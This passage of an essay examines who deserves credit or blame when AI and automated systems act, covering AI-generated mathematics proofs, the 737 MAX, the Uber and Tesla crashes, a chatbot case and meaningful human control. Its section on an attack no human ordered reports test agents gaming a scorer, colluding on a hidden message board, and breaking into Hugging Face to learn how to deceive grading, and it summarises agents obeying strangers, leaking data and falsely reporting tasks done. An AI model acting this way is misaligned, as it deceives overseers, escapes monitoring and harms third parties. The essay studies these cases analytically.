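If people get less credit for good work done with AI, achievement gaps may become common, like the one in the batter's chip case, where nobody deserved credit for the batting. The philosopher John Danaher and Nyholm, who presented such gaps in 2021 as the reverse of responsibility gaps, were concerned about meaningful work. An accountant may be glad that a program finds every error in the books but have less to be proud of.

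Pride also depends on whether people feel that the work is theirs. *Owning what one did not make* (Hong, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this feeling of ownership from making the work and from answering for it, and a person can have one without the others. The feeling tends to grow when people control the work, know it closely and put something of themselves into it. If a secretary drafts an email and a manager approves it, the manager answers for sending it, but the secretary may feel more attached to it.

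Hong and colleagues cite research on the "ghostwriter effect", in which people felt little ownership of a text that AI had personalised for them but still declared themselves its authors. This need not be dishonest, since someone may direct and edit a text thoroughly without feeling attached to it. Hong and colleagues see a problem only when people claim more authorship than they can justify, which they call an authorship legitimation deficit.

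Their main example is an imaginary workshop for personal essays. Before anyone writes, the members agree on two titles, "editorial contributor" and author of a self-expressive essay. Only the second requires the writer to feel that the essay is her own. One writer directs the AI, selects passages and revises them heavily, but the result doesn't feel like hers. She has earned only the first title, although the text and her work would be the same if the essay had felt like her own.

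The paper contains no new data, but it makes testable predictions. People will tend to give up a title they haven't earned if they lose little by taking a more modest one, but they will keep it if their income depends on it. The framework is useful because many disputes about AI and authorship go away once someone chooses a more accurate title. But it should not give feelings too large a role. Outside a workshop with such an agreement, a writer who feels nothing for her essay has still written it, as Hong and colleagues accept.

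### Who proved the theorem?

Mathematicians have had to deal with these distinctions quickly. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that an unreleased model produced. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) adds that almost all the results came from a single agent and a single prompt.

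In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimated very roughly that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. OpenAI counted 63 percent of the 372 problems as fully solved. Forty-two percent of the 372 results came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the proofs and repaired 14 others.

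The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) quotes the mathematician Alex Kontorovich: "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal". The Fields Medal is the best-known prize in mathematics. Because no human did the work, this is an achievement gap of the kind Danaher and Nyholm described, unless somebody else can claim the credit. Mathematicians have discussed crediting the person who wrote the prompt, the company, the model and the people who did earlier work.

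Someone who gives a model a known problem in one prompt has a weak claim to credit for the solution. Prompting the model this way hardly counts as an achievement on Bradford's account, because passing on a problem that other people formulated is neither difficult nor a way of proving anything. Much like the people with the dial, the prompter chose a goal and left the method to the machine.

People who are more involved in prompting a model can have a better claim to authorship. Trombetti (2026), in *ProofForum*, imagines someone who chooses an open problem, guides a model through hundreds or thousands of prompts and selects the final argument. This person is more like an editor who reworks a draft, or like the politician who rejected two of his ghostwriter's versions. Outsiders can tell how involved a prompter was only if they can see the prompts, and Leech and colleagues found that OpenAI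 had published the prompts for only ten of its proofs.

In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) named the OpenAI researchers who had prompted the model and checked the proof. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI objected that the credit belonged to the whole company and that it was wrong to single out the people "at the end of the funnel". In *Authorship in the AI Age*, a post on the same blog, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow agreed with him about the paper on this result, which lists OpenAI as its author. He compared it to the paper that confirmed the Higgs boson, whose author line reads only "ATLAS Collaboration".

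The comparison between OpenAI and the ATLAS collaboration works well for answerability, because an organised group can stand behind a paper and correct it. It works less well for the question of who made the result, because the ATLAS physicists took and analysed the measurements, whereas OpenAI's staff built something that found the proof. OpenAI has a better claim to credit than Sandel's pharmacist, since it built the model and chose the problems, but its achievement is mainly the model, just as the engineer's was the chip.

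OpenAI has distinguished being responsible for a result from producing it. Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* quotes a statement in which the company takes responsibility for the correctness of its results, "while the mathematical arguments themselves were generated by our system." The blog objects that this contradicts the Leiden Declaration, which insists on human authorship. But the statement is at least open about the model's role. Putting a mathematician's name on an argument they had only checked, without mentioning the model, would be more misleading.

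### What journals can and cannot record

Computational Complexity reports that most publishers follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, which holds that an AI tool cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for the work, declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright. These reasons explain why a model can't answer for a paper. They don't establish who found the argument, so a journal can apply the rule correctly and still mislead readers about who did.

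Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, therefore wants journals and conferences to require detailed disclosure of how authors used AI. He begins the essay with such a disclosure, stating that he used a model to find and check facts, recall words and help with the bibliography, and that he did all the writing.

Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, would go further and subtract from a person's credit everything that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if the person did it by hand. That would leave only contributions such as choosing the problem, making the decisive observation or inventing a concept. This may help a committee decide whom to hire, since it shows what a person can add to the tools. But it fails as an account of who did what, because a mathematician who spent six years on a proof did no less work just because a model could reproduce it a year later.

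Some mathematicians think their colleagues worry too much about the human route to a discovery. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász asks readers to imagine cancer researchers who refuse to find a cure with AI because they value the process of running experiments. He thinks the aim of mathematics is to increase public knowledge, whoever or whatever finds it, though people may still value a human proof as they value a handcrafted object. If a theorem is useful, the public has good reason to welcome it even when AI finds it, but its usefulness doesn't determine who deserves credit.

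### The people who had the ideas first

Researchers whose earlier work is used without credit have the clearest grievance. In August 2026 OpenAI announced ten results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Howlett reports in *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that two of the most exciting results used recent ideas without proper credit. One improved the best estimate of how tightly balls can fit together in spaces with very many dimensions. It depended on an argument from a 2016 paper by Steven Miller and a collaborator, which the new paper presented as original. The other built on papers from 2016 and 2019. OpenAI later corrected its press release, which had said that there had been no progress on the problems for at least a decade.

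The dispute grew in September, when OpenAI solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The company proved that under the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, an initially smooth flow can become infinitely fast at a point. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that some 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours and exchanged almost 5 million messages. The mathematicians who coordinated the agents did not contribute as experts on the subject, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026).

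The strategy came from two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They had learned to combine infinitely many well-behaved solutions into one that breaks down, but the force acting on their fluid was not smooth enough to meet the conditions of the prize. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called them the heroes of the story.

Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge also had a claim, having just solved closely related problems with the help of several AI models, including OpenAI's. OpenAI acknowledged that rumours of their progress had prompted its own attempt and conceded that they had solved one of those problems first. Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents might have benefited from the pair's work using OpenAI's models, which the company denies. Voss (2026), in *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes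 Proof*, reports that 25 Fields Medalists then signed an open letter criticising AI labs for putting speed ahead of verification and attribution.

Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa can deserve full credit for their strategy without anyone else deserving less for finishing the proof, as in Douglas's case of the shop robbers. But only one party can be first, and each problem has only one prize. Nor can a citation give them the chance to finish the proof themselves, which Martínez-Zoroa said would have been nice.

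Citations would still help. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), whose recommendations draw on more than 600 replies from the mathematical community, asks AI labs to cite the papers that first introduced an idea, even if a model found it independently. This is the right rule because it is hard to show that a model did not pick up the idea in training. Juhász compares a model that repeats an idea from its training to a mathematician who forgets a conversation and later "rediscovers" what he heard in it.

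Under the recommendations, labs should also publish the prompts, the computing time and cost, and the number of comparable problems the model failed to solve. OpenAI's October release, a week later, included only some of this information. Torres (2026) reports in *No. 031* that by the end of the month, Terence Tao had announced a public project in which mathematicians could add missing citations and rewrite unclear proofs. Torres also found that mathematicians had not yet agreed on how to assign credit.

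### Who could collect the prize?

OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the Millennium Prize, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*. But nobody applies for the prize, according to the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022). The institute decides whether to consider a solution once a suitable journal or other outlet has published it, at least two years have passed and mathematicians generally accept it. It may then give the prize to one person, divide it among several solvers or give it to nobody.

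The rules also require the institute to consider whether a solution depends crucially on insights that other people published earlier, and allow it to include those people in the award, so Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa could share a prize for a proof that they did not complete. If the institute can't settle who deserves the credit, it may give no prize. Grigori Perelman solved another of the seven problems, the Poincaré conjecture. According to Daily Baltic, he refused the money because the institute had not also honoured Richard Hamilton, whose work he considered important to his own.

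The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, is a harder case. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced that AI had produced a proof and that Lean had verified it. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objected that no human could reasonably claim to understand the proof or be responsible for it.

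It was right about understanding but too sweeping about responsibility. Alpöge and Anthropic can answer for the announcement, and for whether the statement Lean checked is the Riemann hypothesis. The computer checked each step, so the proof's correctness doesn't depend on their word. They can't yet explain why the argument works, which mathematicians normally expect an author to do.

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) called the announcement historic and said that the principles behind the institute's rules still apply, including "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". Somebody will therefore have to work out why the proof is true before the institute can consider a prize for it. That could take years and would be a considerable achievement, which would clearly belong to whoever did it. Yet the rules provide for people whose insights came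 before a solution and have no provision for someone who explains it afterwards.

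## When automated systems do harm, who turns out to have been in control?

After a fatal crash, the maker, the owner and the operator of a machine all have reason to say that somebody else was in control. Investigators and courts then have to establish what each of them knew and could have done. Their findings are a better test of whether authorship shifts than imaginary cases about batters, because the people involved have a lot to lose and can challenge the evidence.

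### Aircraft that limit their pilots

In an Airbus A320, which airlines have flown since 1988, the pilot's stick sends signals to computers, which move the control surfaces on the wings and tail. The computers normally keep the aircraft within fixed limits. Holding the stick hard over banks the aircraft to 67 degrees at most. Pulling it all the way back produces as much lift as the wing can give without stalling, which happens when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle. Boeing designed its 777 so that a pilot can exceed similar limits by pulling harder.

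Captain Chesley Sullenberger ran into these limits in January 2009, when birds disabled both engines of his A320 and he landed it on the Hudson River. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that in the last seconds the software held the nose a little lower than he commanded. It also let him pull the stick all the way back without risk of stalling. We would still credit the landing to Sullenberger rather than Airbus, because he chose the river and flew the approach, while the engineers had set the limits two decades earlier with no particular landing in mind.

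The limits work only if the computers have correct information about the aircraft. In October 2008, a faulty unit on a Qantas A330 sent the flight computers false readings of the angle at which the wing met the air. The computers responded as if the aircraft were about to stall and pushed the nose down. The captain pulled back on his stick, but at first the aircraft didn't seem to respond. The dive injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers. Australian investigators traced it to a weakness in how the software filtered out false readings, and judged that the crew had responded properly. By Aristotle's standard, the dive was not the captain's act, because its cause lay outside him.

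### The 737 MAX

Boeing gave its 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s had and mounted them further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. To compensate, it added software called MCAS, which moved part of the tail to bring the nose down whenever a sensor indicated that the wing was at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual and assumed that a crew would recognise a malfunction and start correcting it within three seconds.

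On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with a replacement sensor that read 21 degrees too high. The false reading caused MCAS, an automated flight-control system, to push the nose down. The captain raised it again with a switch on his control column, and five seconds after he let go, MCAS pushed it down again. After correcting it more than 20 times, he handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter. The aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

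Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, calls MCAS "undisclosed" in its *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) and reports that the aircraft had had similar problems on its previous flight. That earlier crew switched off the electric motor that moves the tail, flew on to Jakarta and left an incomplete record of the fault. The pilots of the next flight could have used the same switches, but they would first have had to recognise, among several other warnings, the failure of a system that nobody had told them about.

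The investigators listed nine contributing factors, including the single sensor. According to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019), they counted anything whose absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe. This is a test of causation, the easiest of the five tests of authorship to pass. It is useful for preventing another crash, since removing any one factor may help, but it doesn't settle who was to blame, because a mechanic's incomplete check and a company's decision to hide a system from pilots both pass it.

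The second crash, in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 157 people. By then Boeing had sent airlines a bulletin on how to respond, and the pilots did use the switches to cut off the motor that moves the tail. But they had left the engines at take-off power, and the plane was going too fast for them to turn the wheel that moves the tail by hand. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS. The NTSB agreed about the software but thought the Ethiopian report said too little about how the crew had flown.

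Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, said a few weeks later that in some cases the pilots had not completely followed procedures. Congressional investigators then found that in 2015 a Boeing engineer had asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In 2021, Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, mostly in compensation, to resolve a criminal charge that it had deceived the US aviation regulator about MCAS. The agreement attributed the deception to two of Boeing's technical pilots. Prosecutors tried one of them, Mark Forkner, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. A judge dismissed the charge against Boeing in November 2025, after the company reached another agreement with the government.

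Nobody intended the dives. The pilots fought them, and the designers, who had set how far and how often MCAS could push the nose down, meant it to make the aircraft safer to handle. Boeing authored a dangerous design and the decision not to tell pilots about it. It had to answer for 346 deaths because of those two acts, although it was not the author of the deaths as an assassin would be.

### Blaming the nearest human

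Muilenburg's remark threatened to create what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a *moral crumple zone*, in which a human operator who had little control takes the blame for an accident and so protects the technology and the company behind it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. One of her main examples in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the computers stopped protecting the aircraft from stalling. A pilot kept pulling the nose up until the plane stalled, and all 228 people on board died. Elish thought that accounts of the crash focused on the pilots' mistakes and gave too little weight to how automation had contributed to them.

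The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had explained such mistakes long before, in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She observed that designers automate a job because they think people are unreliable, but leave people to do whatever the designers can't work out how to automate. The operator ends up watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Even a motivated person can't pay attention for much more than half an hour to a display on which little happens. Taking over is also hard, because skills fade without practice, and an operator who has to step in needs more skill than usual, since something has already gone wrong. If designers use a computer because it decides faster than a person can, the operator can't check its decisions in time.

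Bainbridge's last irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human, may require the largest investment in training. Flight 447 is a good example, because its pilots were used to an aircraft that prevented stalls and had little practice flying without that protection.

Bainbridge explains why operators fail, and Elish examines who gets blamed afterwards. An operator may have failed for the reasons Bainbridge gave and still deserve some blame, for example because she made herself less attentive than she had to be.

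### The safety driver in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's automated test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel, and her job was to watch the road and take over if the system made a mistake. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's records.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
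|---|---|
| 5.6 | The system detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | It changed the classification several times, and each time ignored her earlier movements when predicting her path |
| 1.2 | It registered that a collision was imminent, but held back any response for one second |
| 0.2 | It sounded an alert and began to slow the car |
| 0.02 | Vasquez took hold of the steering wheel |

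Uber's engineers had decided most of this in advance. They had built in the one-second delay because the system raised too many false alarms, and they relied on the human to brake in an emergency. Their software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a marked crosswalk. They had also set Volvo's emergency braking to be off whenever their software was driving. A few months earlier, Uber had reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one.

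Vasquez spent about a third of the trip looking down, and her phone was streaming a television show. She looked up about a second before the crash. Police concluded that an attentive driver could have stopped in time. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. In 2019, a prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime, and the company settled with members of Herzberg's family. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

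This looks like a textbook moral crumple zone, since the only person convicted had not designed any of the system. But Elish's phrase "little control" doesn't quite fit Vasquez, who had a brake pedal, a steering wheel and several seconds to use them. Bainbridge explains why a driver's attention might wander after weeks of uneventful trips, but watching a television show makes that much more likely. Vasquez could fairly be asked to answer for not watching the road. Uber could also fairly be asked why it had made a stranger's life depend on one bored employee, particularly as it rarely checked the recordings from its driver-facing cameras, but no criminal court ever asked it.

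### Two-thirds driver, one-third Tesla

Drivers who own their cars have more say in how they use them. George McGee bought a Tesla Model S in early 2019, partly to make a 100-mile drive easier. Its Autopilot system kept the car in its lane and controlled its speed, but left the driver responsible for watching the road. On 25 April he was driving with Autopilot on near his home in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to pick it up. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

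The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out what each side accepted before the trial. Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles an hour on such a road, but McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode that limit while the car kept steering. About 66 seconds before the crash, a dashboard message warned him that the cruise control would not brake. The car then detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the parked car, but it gave no audible warning and never applied its emergency brakes. Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before impact.

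McGee admitted that watching for stop signs had been his job. He also testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. During his three months with the car, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for not paying attention. He would often pull over, shift into park and back into drive, and resume using it. Tesla recorded this misuse but did little to restrict him. Its manual told drivers to use automatic steering only on highways and other roads with limited access, but the car allowed it on this road, where access was not limited.

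Tesla blamed McGee alone. Nyholm reports that in 2016, after an earlier fatal crash with Autopilot on, Tesla likewise said the customer is "always in control and responsible", whereas Google accepted some responsibility when one of its automated cars hit a bus that year. In *Benavides*, the judge let the claims about defective design and inadequate warnings go to a jury. *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (Stempel, 2025) reports her ruling that McGee's admission did not automatically make him solely responsible, given what he had expected Autopilot to do.

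In August 2025 the jury assigned 67 percent of the fault to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla. Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending.

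The U.S. Chamber of Commerce makes the best argument for Tesla in its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). The Chamber contends that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented this crash, and that carmakers will stop offering safety features if each one creates a duty to add more. The plaintiffs wanted the car to check with a camera that drivers were watching the road, to brake for obstacles outside the lane, and to block the use of Autopilot where Tesla had not designed it to work. The Chamber replies that such features were not standard at the time, and that a car that brakes for objects beside the road may also brake when nothing is there and cause a crash behind it.

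This is a reasonable objection to the extra braking, but a weaker one to the block. The car already applied a lower speed limit when it was not on a highway, so it had some way to detect the type of road. Tesla could have used the same information to block Autopilot there. That might not have saved Benavides Leon, though. The plaintiffs' own experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone in any car, and that other drivers had run the same stop sign without Autopilot.

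Some critics also find it odd to punish the party with the smaller share of the fault. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) stresses that the jury held the driver primarily responsible. But the jurors could not have punished the driver, McGee, because he was not a defendant in this trial. The victims' side had sued him separately and settled, as Fortune (2025) reported. The percentages had to add up to 100 because they were used to divide the compensation. They do not mean that Tesla's design made McGee a third less to blame for taking his eyes off the road.

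McGee was not a moral crumple zone either, because he had more control than anyone else in the final seconds. He was the author of the decision to reach for the phone at that speed, and Tesla was the author of a system that took over enough of the driving to make this seem safe and let him back in after 23 lockouts. Neither meant to hurt anyone. The case would look different if he had taken over completely. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports a Texas crash in which the driver overrode Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down and killed a woman in her home. McGee never pressed the pedal more than a fifth of the way, so Autopilot stayed on.

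Boeing paid under its agreement with prosecutors, Uber paid in a settlement, and Tesla will have to pay under a jury's verdict unless it wins its appeal. Yet the individuals who appeared in criminal court were a safety driver and a technical pilot. Three examples are too few to prove a pattern, but one is plausible because a criminal conviction usually requires a guilty state of mind, and it is easier to establish what one driver was looking at than what a whole engineering department knew. Volkswagen's managers and engineers went to prison because they had cheated on purpose and prosecutors could prove it. When designers are only careless, Elish's warning seems to apply better to criminal trials than to claims for damages.

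### An airline and its chatbot

Air Canada tried the opposite of a moral crumple zone by blaming the machine. In November 2022, a chatbot on its website told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the cheaper bereavement fare within 90 days. On another page of the site, which the chatbot linked to, the airline stated that it gave no such refunds after travel. Moffatt flew and applied for the lower fare, but Air Canada refused.

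In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline told a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called that "a remarkable submission". It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

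Nobody at Air Canada wrote the false answer or knew that Moffatt had received it, so by Aristotle's test no employee told him anything untrue. The airline was still responsible for the statement because it had put the chatbot on its website to answer customers' questions. Hobbes would have left it to Moffatt to find out what the chatbot was authorised to say, but the tribunal saw no reason why he should have known that one part of the website was more reliable than another. Its decision does not bind other courts, but the tribunal applied ordinary principles of negligence and didn't need a theory about whether a chatbot can act.

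### An attack that no human ordered

Air Canada wanted its chatbot to answer questions about fares, but in July 2026, AI agents did something their makers had told them not to do. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with cybersecurity exercises, and launched tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep apart. Some of them found a way to communicate, and hundreds went on to break into the computer systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

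METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated with another research group, Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI's instructions told each agent to solve its exercise in one specified way and said it would fail if it used any other, but many exercises could not be solved that way. The agents quickly found a way to produce the right answers without doing the exercises, then worried that the automatic scorer would detect this. Most joined the attack to find out how the scorer worked so they could deceive it.

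OpenAI did not know at first that its own agents were responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a worried customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI found evidence of its agents' role only on 20 July and said so publicly a day later.

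OpenAI was a cause of the attack, since it built the agents and started the test, but it did not intend the attack and had no effective control over what it had not noticed. Hobbes's steward is a better comparison than Johnson's landmine, because the agents acted outside their commission. Soldiers who bury a mine intend it to explode under somebody, whereas OpenAI had ruled out this sort of conduct. Hobbes would have made the steward the only author of such a deed. OpenAI also did not adopt the attack afterwards, unlike the business owner who kept the money his agent had extracted with threats.

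The agents, which pursued a plan for days, are stronger candidates for authorship than any machine discussed so far. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents recognised the attack as out of bounds and unethical, but joined because they were inclined to help their peers and thought this would do so. At least one agent concluded that the activity was malicious and stayed out, so agents of this kind could at least take the objection into account. Their written reasoning predicts what they did far better than anything a human at OpenAI wanted, though one can doubt that it reveals their real intentions.

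Perhaps the group as a whole was the author. One agent named itself PHASEONE[big] and handed out hundreds of assignments. Others recruited volunteers to spoil their own chances on the test to gather information for everyone. The agents were more organised than a crowd, but they sometimes fell into conflict, and the attack faded once many of them, including its main coordinators, had reached the end of their runs. The group resembled a gang more than a company because it did not reliably replace the leaders it lost.

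It is probably most accurate to say that the agents carried out the attack together and that no human was its author. But none of the agents can be held to account, because OpenAI can shut an agent down or retrain the model but cannot get it to accept a penalty or make amends. Responsibility therefore falls on OpenAI for its own acts. It gave the agents very large budgets for tasks that some of them could not complete, switched off certain safeguards for the test, and relied on monitoring that failed to raise the alarm. It had also trained agents to collaborate in some situations. Agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May, and OpenAI has conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a quicker response.

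How much blame OpenAI deserves depends on what its staff noticed at the time and how the agents came to behave as they did. Wijk and colleagues could not settle either question, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the adequacy of its safeguards and the origins of the behaviour in training. They also ran into one of Bainbridge's ironies, because there was too much material for people to read and they had AI agents analyse it. The model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, was one of the two that had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

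California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). California need not show that anyone at OpenAI ordered or wanted the break-in, just as a dog's owner may have to pay for a bite he never wanted. OpenAI can reply that foreseeing some cheating on a test is different from foreseeing that hundreds of agents would attack another company.

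A prosecutor would find it harder to hold anyone guilty of the break-in itself. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) considers what happens when someone gives an AI agent a lawful goal and it commits a crime on the way. The person lacks the intent that most serious crimes require, and the law does not recognise an AI system as capable of having a guilty mind. Krook proposes relying more on recklessness and on strict liability, which does not require proof of a guilty state of mind. Recklessness is the better basis where prosecutors can prove it, because it holds people responsible for a risk they knowingly took.

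### Owners, providers and strangers

OpenAI built, instructed and ran its agents, so there was only one company to question. But most people who use an AI agent depend on a model from one company and software from another. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six such agents email accounts, a chat service, their own files and control over a computer. For two weeks, twenty researchers interacted with the agents and tried to make them fail.

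The researchers got the agents to fail in many ways. Agents took instructions from people who had no authority over them, disclosed sensitive information and wasted computing resources. One agent, which had no tool for deleting an email, disabled its email program to protect a secret, without properly checking that the secret was gone. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when it had not. Because the researchers set out to cause trouble, their eleven case studies show that such failures can happen, but not how often they do.

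Shapira and colleagues distinguish the *owner*, who sets up an agent and can change its permissions, from the *provider*, the company that supplies the model, and the *non-owner*, anyone else who communicates with the agent. The owner influences the agent through written instructions and permissions, and the provider through training. The agents could also rewrite their own instructions during a conversation, so a stranger might affect an agent's behavior long after the conversation ended.

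Suppose a stranger persuades an agent by email to send him its owner's bank details. The stranger is the clearest author of the theft, because he intended it and used the agent to carry it out, but he may be impossible to find. The owner could have given the agent less access, the provider could have trained it to be more suspicious, and the makers of the software that connects the two could have required proof of identity. Each can say the others were better placed to prevent the theft. Shapira and colleagues leave open how to divide responsibility among them, and use the word only for the accountability of people and institutions.

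It would be sensible to ask, as the court did with Tesla, who knew about the weakness and could have corrected it at a reasonable cost. An owner who ignored repeated warnings is more to blame than one who followed the provider's advice. If thousands of agents share a weakness, the provider or the software maker is usually best placed to fix it. But an owner can limit what an agent can access, and is often the only one who knows which of their files are sensitive.

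AI agents can also hire people through a platform Krook describes, called RentAHuman, where they pay human workers to run errands. If an agent sends a courier to collect a parcel that turns out to be stolen, the courier may not have known he was taking part in a crime. He is like a person shoved into someone else, except that he chose to run the errand. Krook accepts that such a worker's liability should normally depend on what he knew, but also proposes strict liability for workers where the risks are common knowledge. That would be a mistake. It would make the courier a moral crumple zone, since he is the easiest person for the police to find and may know less about the plan than anyone else involved.

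## What would keep a human in control of what a machine does?

Uber's test car in Tempe had a person behind the wheel when it killed a pedestrian. Armies often promise that a human will stay in charge of their autonomous weapons. The campaign group Article 36 doubted that a human's mere presence gave much control, and asked for *meaningful human control*. Governments and engineers adopted the phrase, though for some years nobody had a detailed account of what it required.

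### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, based their account of human control on a theory of responsibility for ordinary actions by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, a person is responsible for an action only if the process that led to it responds to reasons. A man with agoraphobia doesn't meet this requirement if he sees someone in trouble outside and knows he should help but can't make himself leave the house. The process must also be the person's own, which rules out brainwashing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treated a machine as part of the process through which people act, and turned these requirements into two conditions for human control.

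The first is *tracking*. The machine must respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. Whether it does depends on what would have happened had things been different. For a weapon, and for the reason that one should not kill children, tracking requires roughly this:

1. If there were children at the target, the system would detect them.
2. If there were no children there, it would not report any.
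3. If what it detected gave the relevant people a reason to hold fire, it would hold fire.

A good record is not enough to show that a system meets these requirements. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to distinguish photographs of wolves from those of huskies and seemed to make no mistakes. But it was classifying the photographs by their background, because most of the wolves stood in snow, and it would have labeled a husky in snow as a wolf.

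The second condition is *tracing*. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may fairly hold them responsible for those effects. The name comes from cases such as drunk driving, where a driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but we trace responsibility back to the decision to drink.

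The two conditions do not guarantee that the machine does anything good. Suppose a commander knows that a weapon cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers and uses it on a town because that suits her plan. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count this as meaningful human control, because the weapon's behavior fits her reasons for using it and she understands both the weapon and her position. The attack is a war crime, and she is clearly its author.

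### Ten seconds to approve a target

Suppose a soldier sits at a screen where a targeting system proposes vehicles to strike. For each one, she sees a grainy picture from above, the words "rocket launcher" and a confidence score of 91 percent. She has ten seconds to approve the strike by pressing a button, or the proposal lapses. During a six-hour shift she approves 200 proposals, and no missile leaves without her approval.

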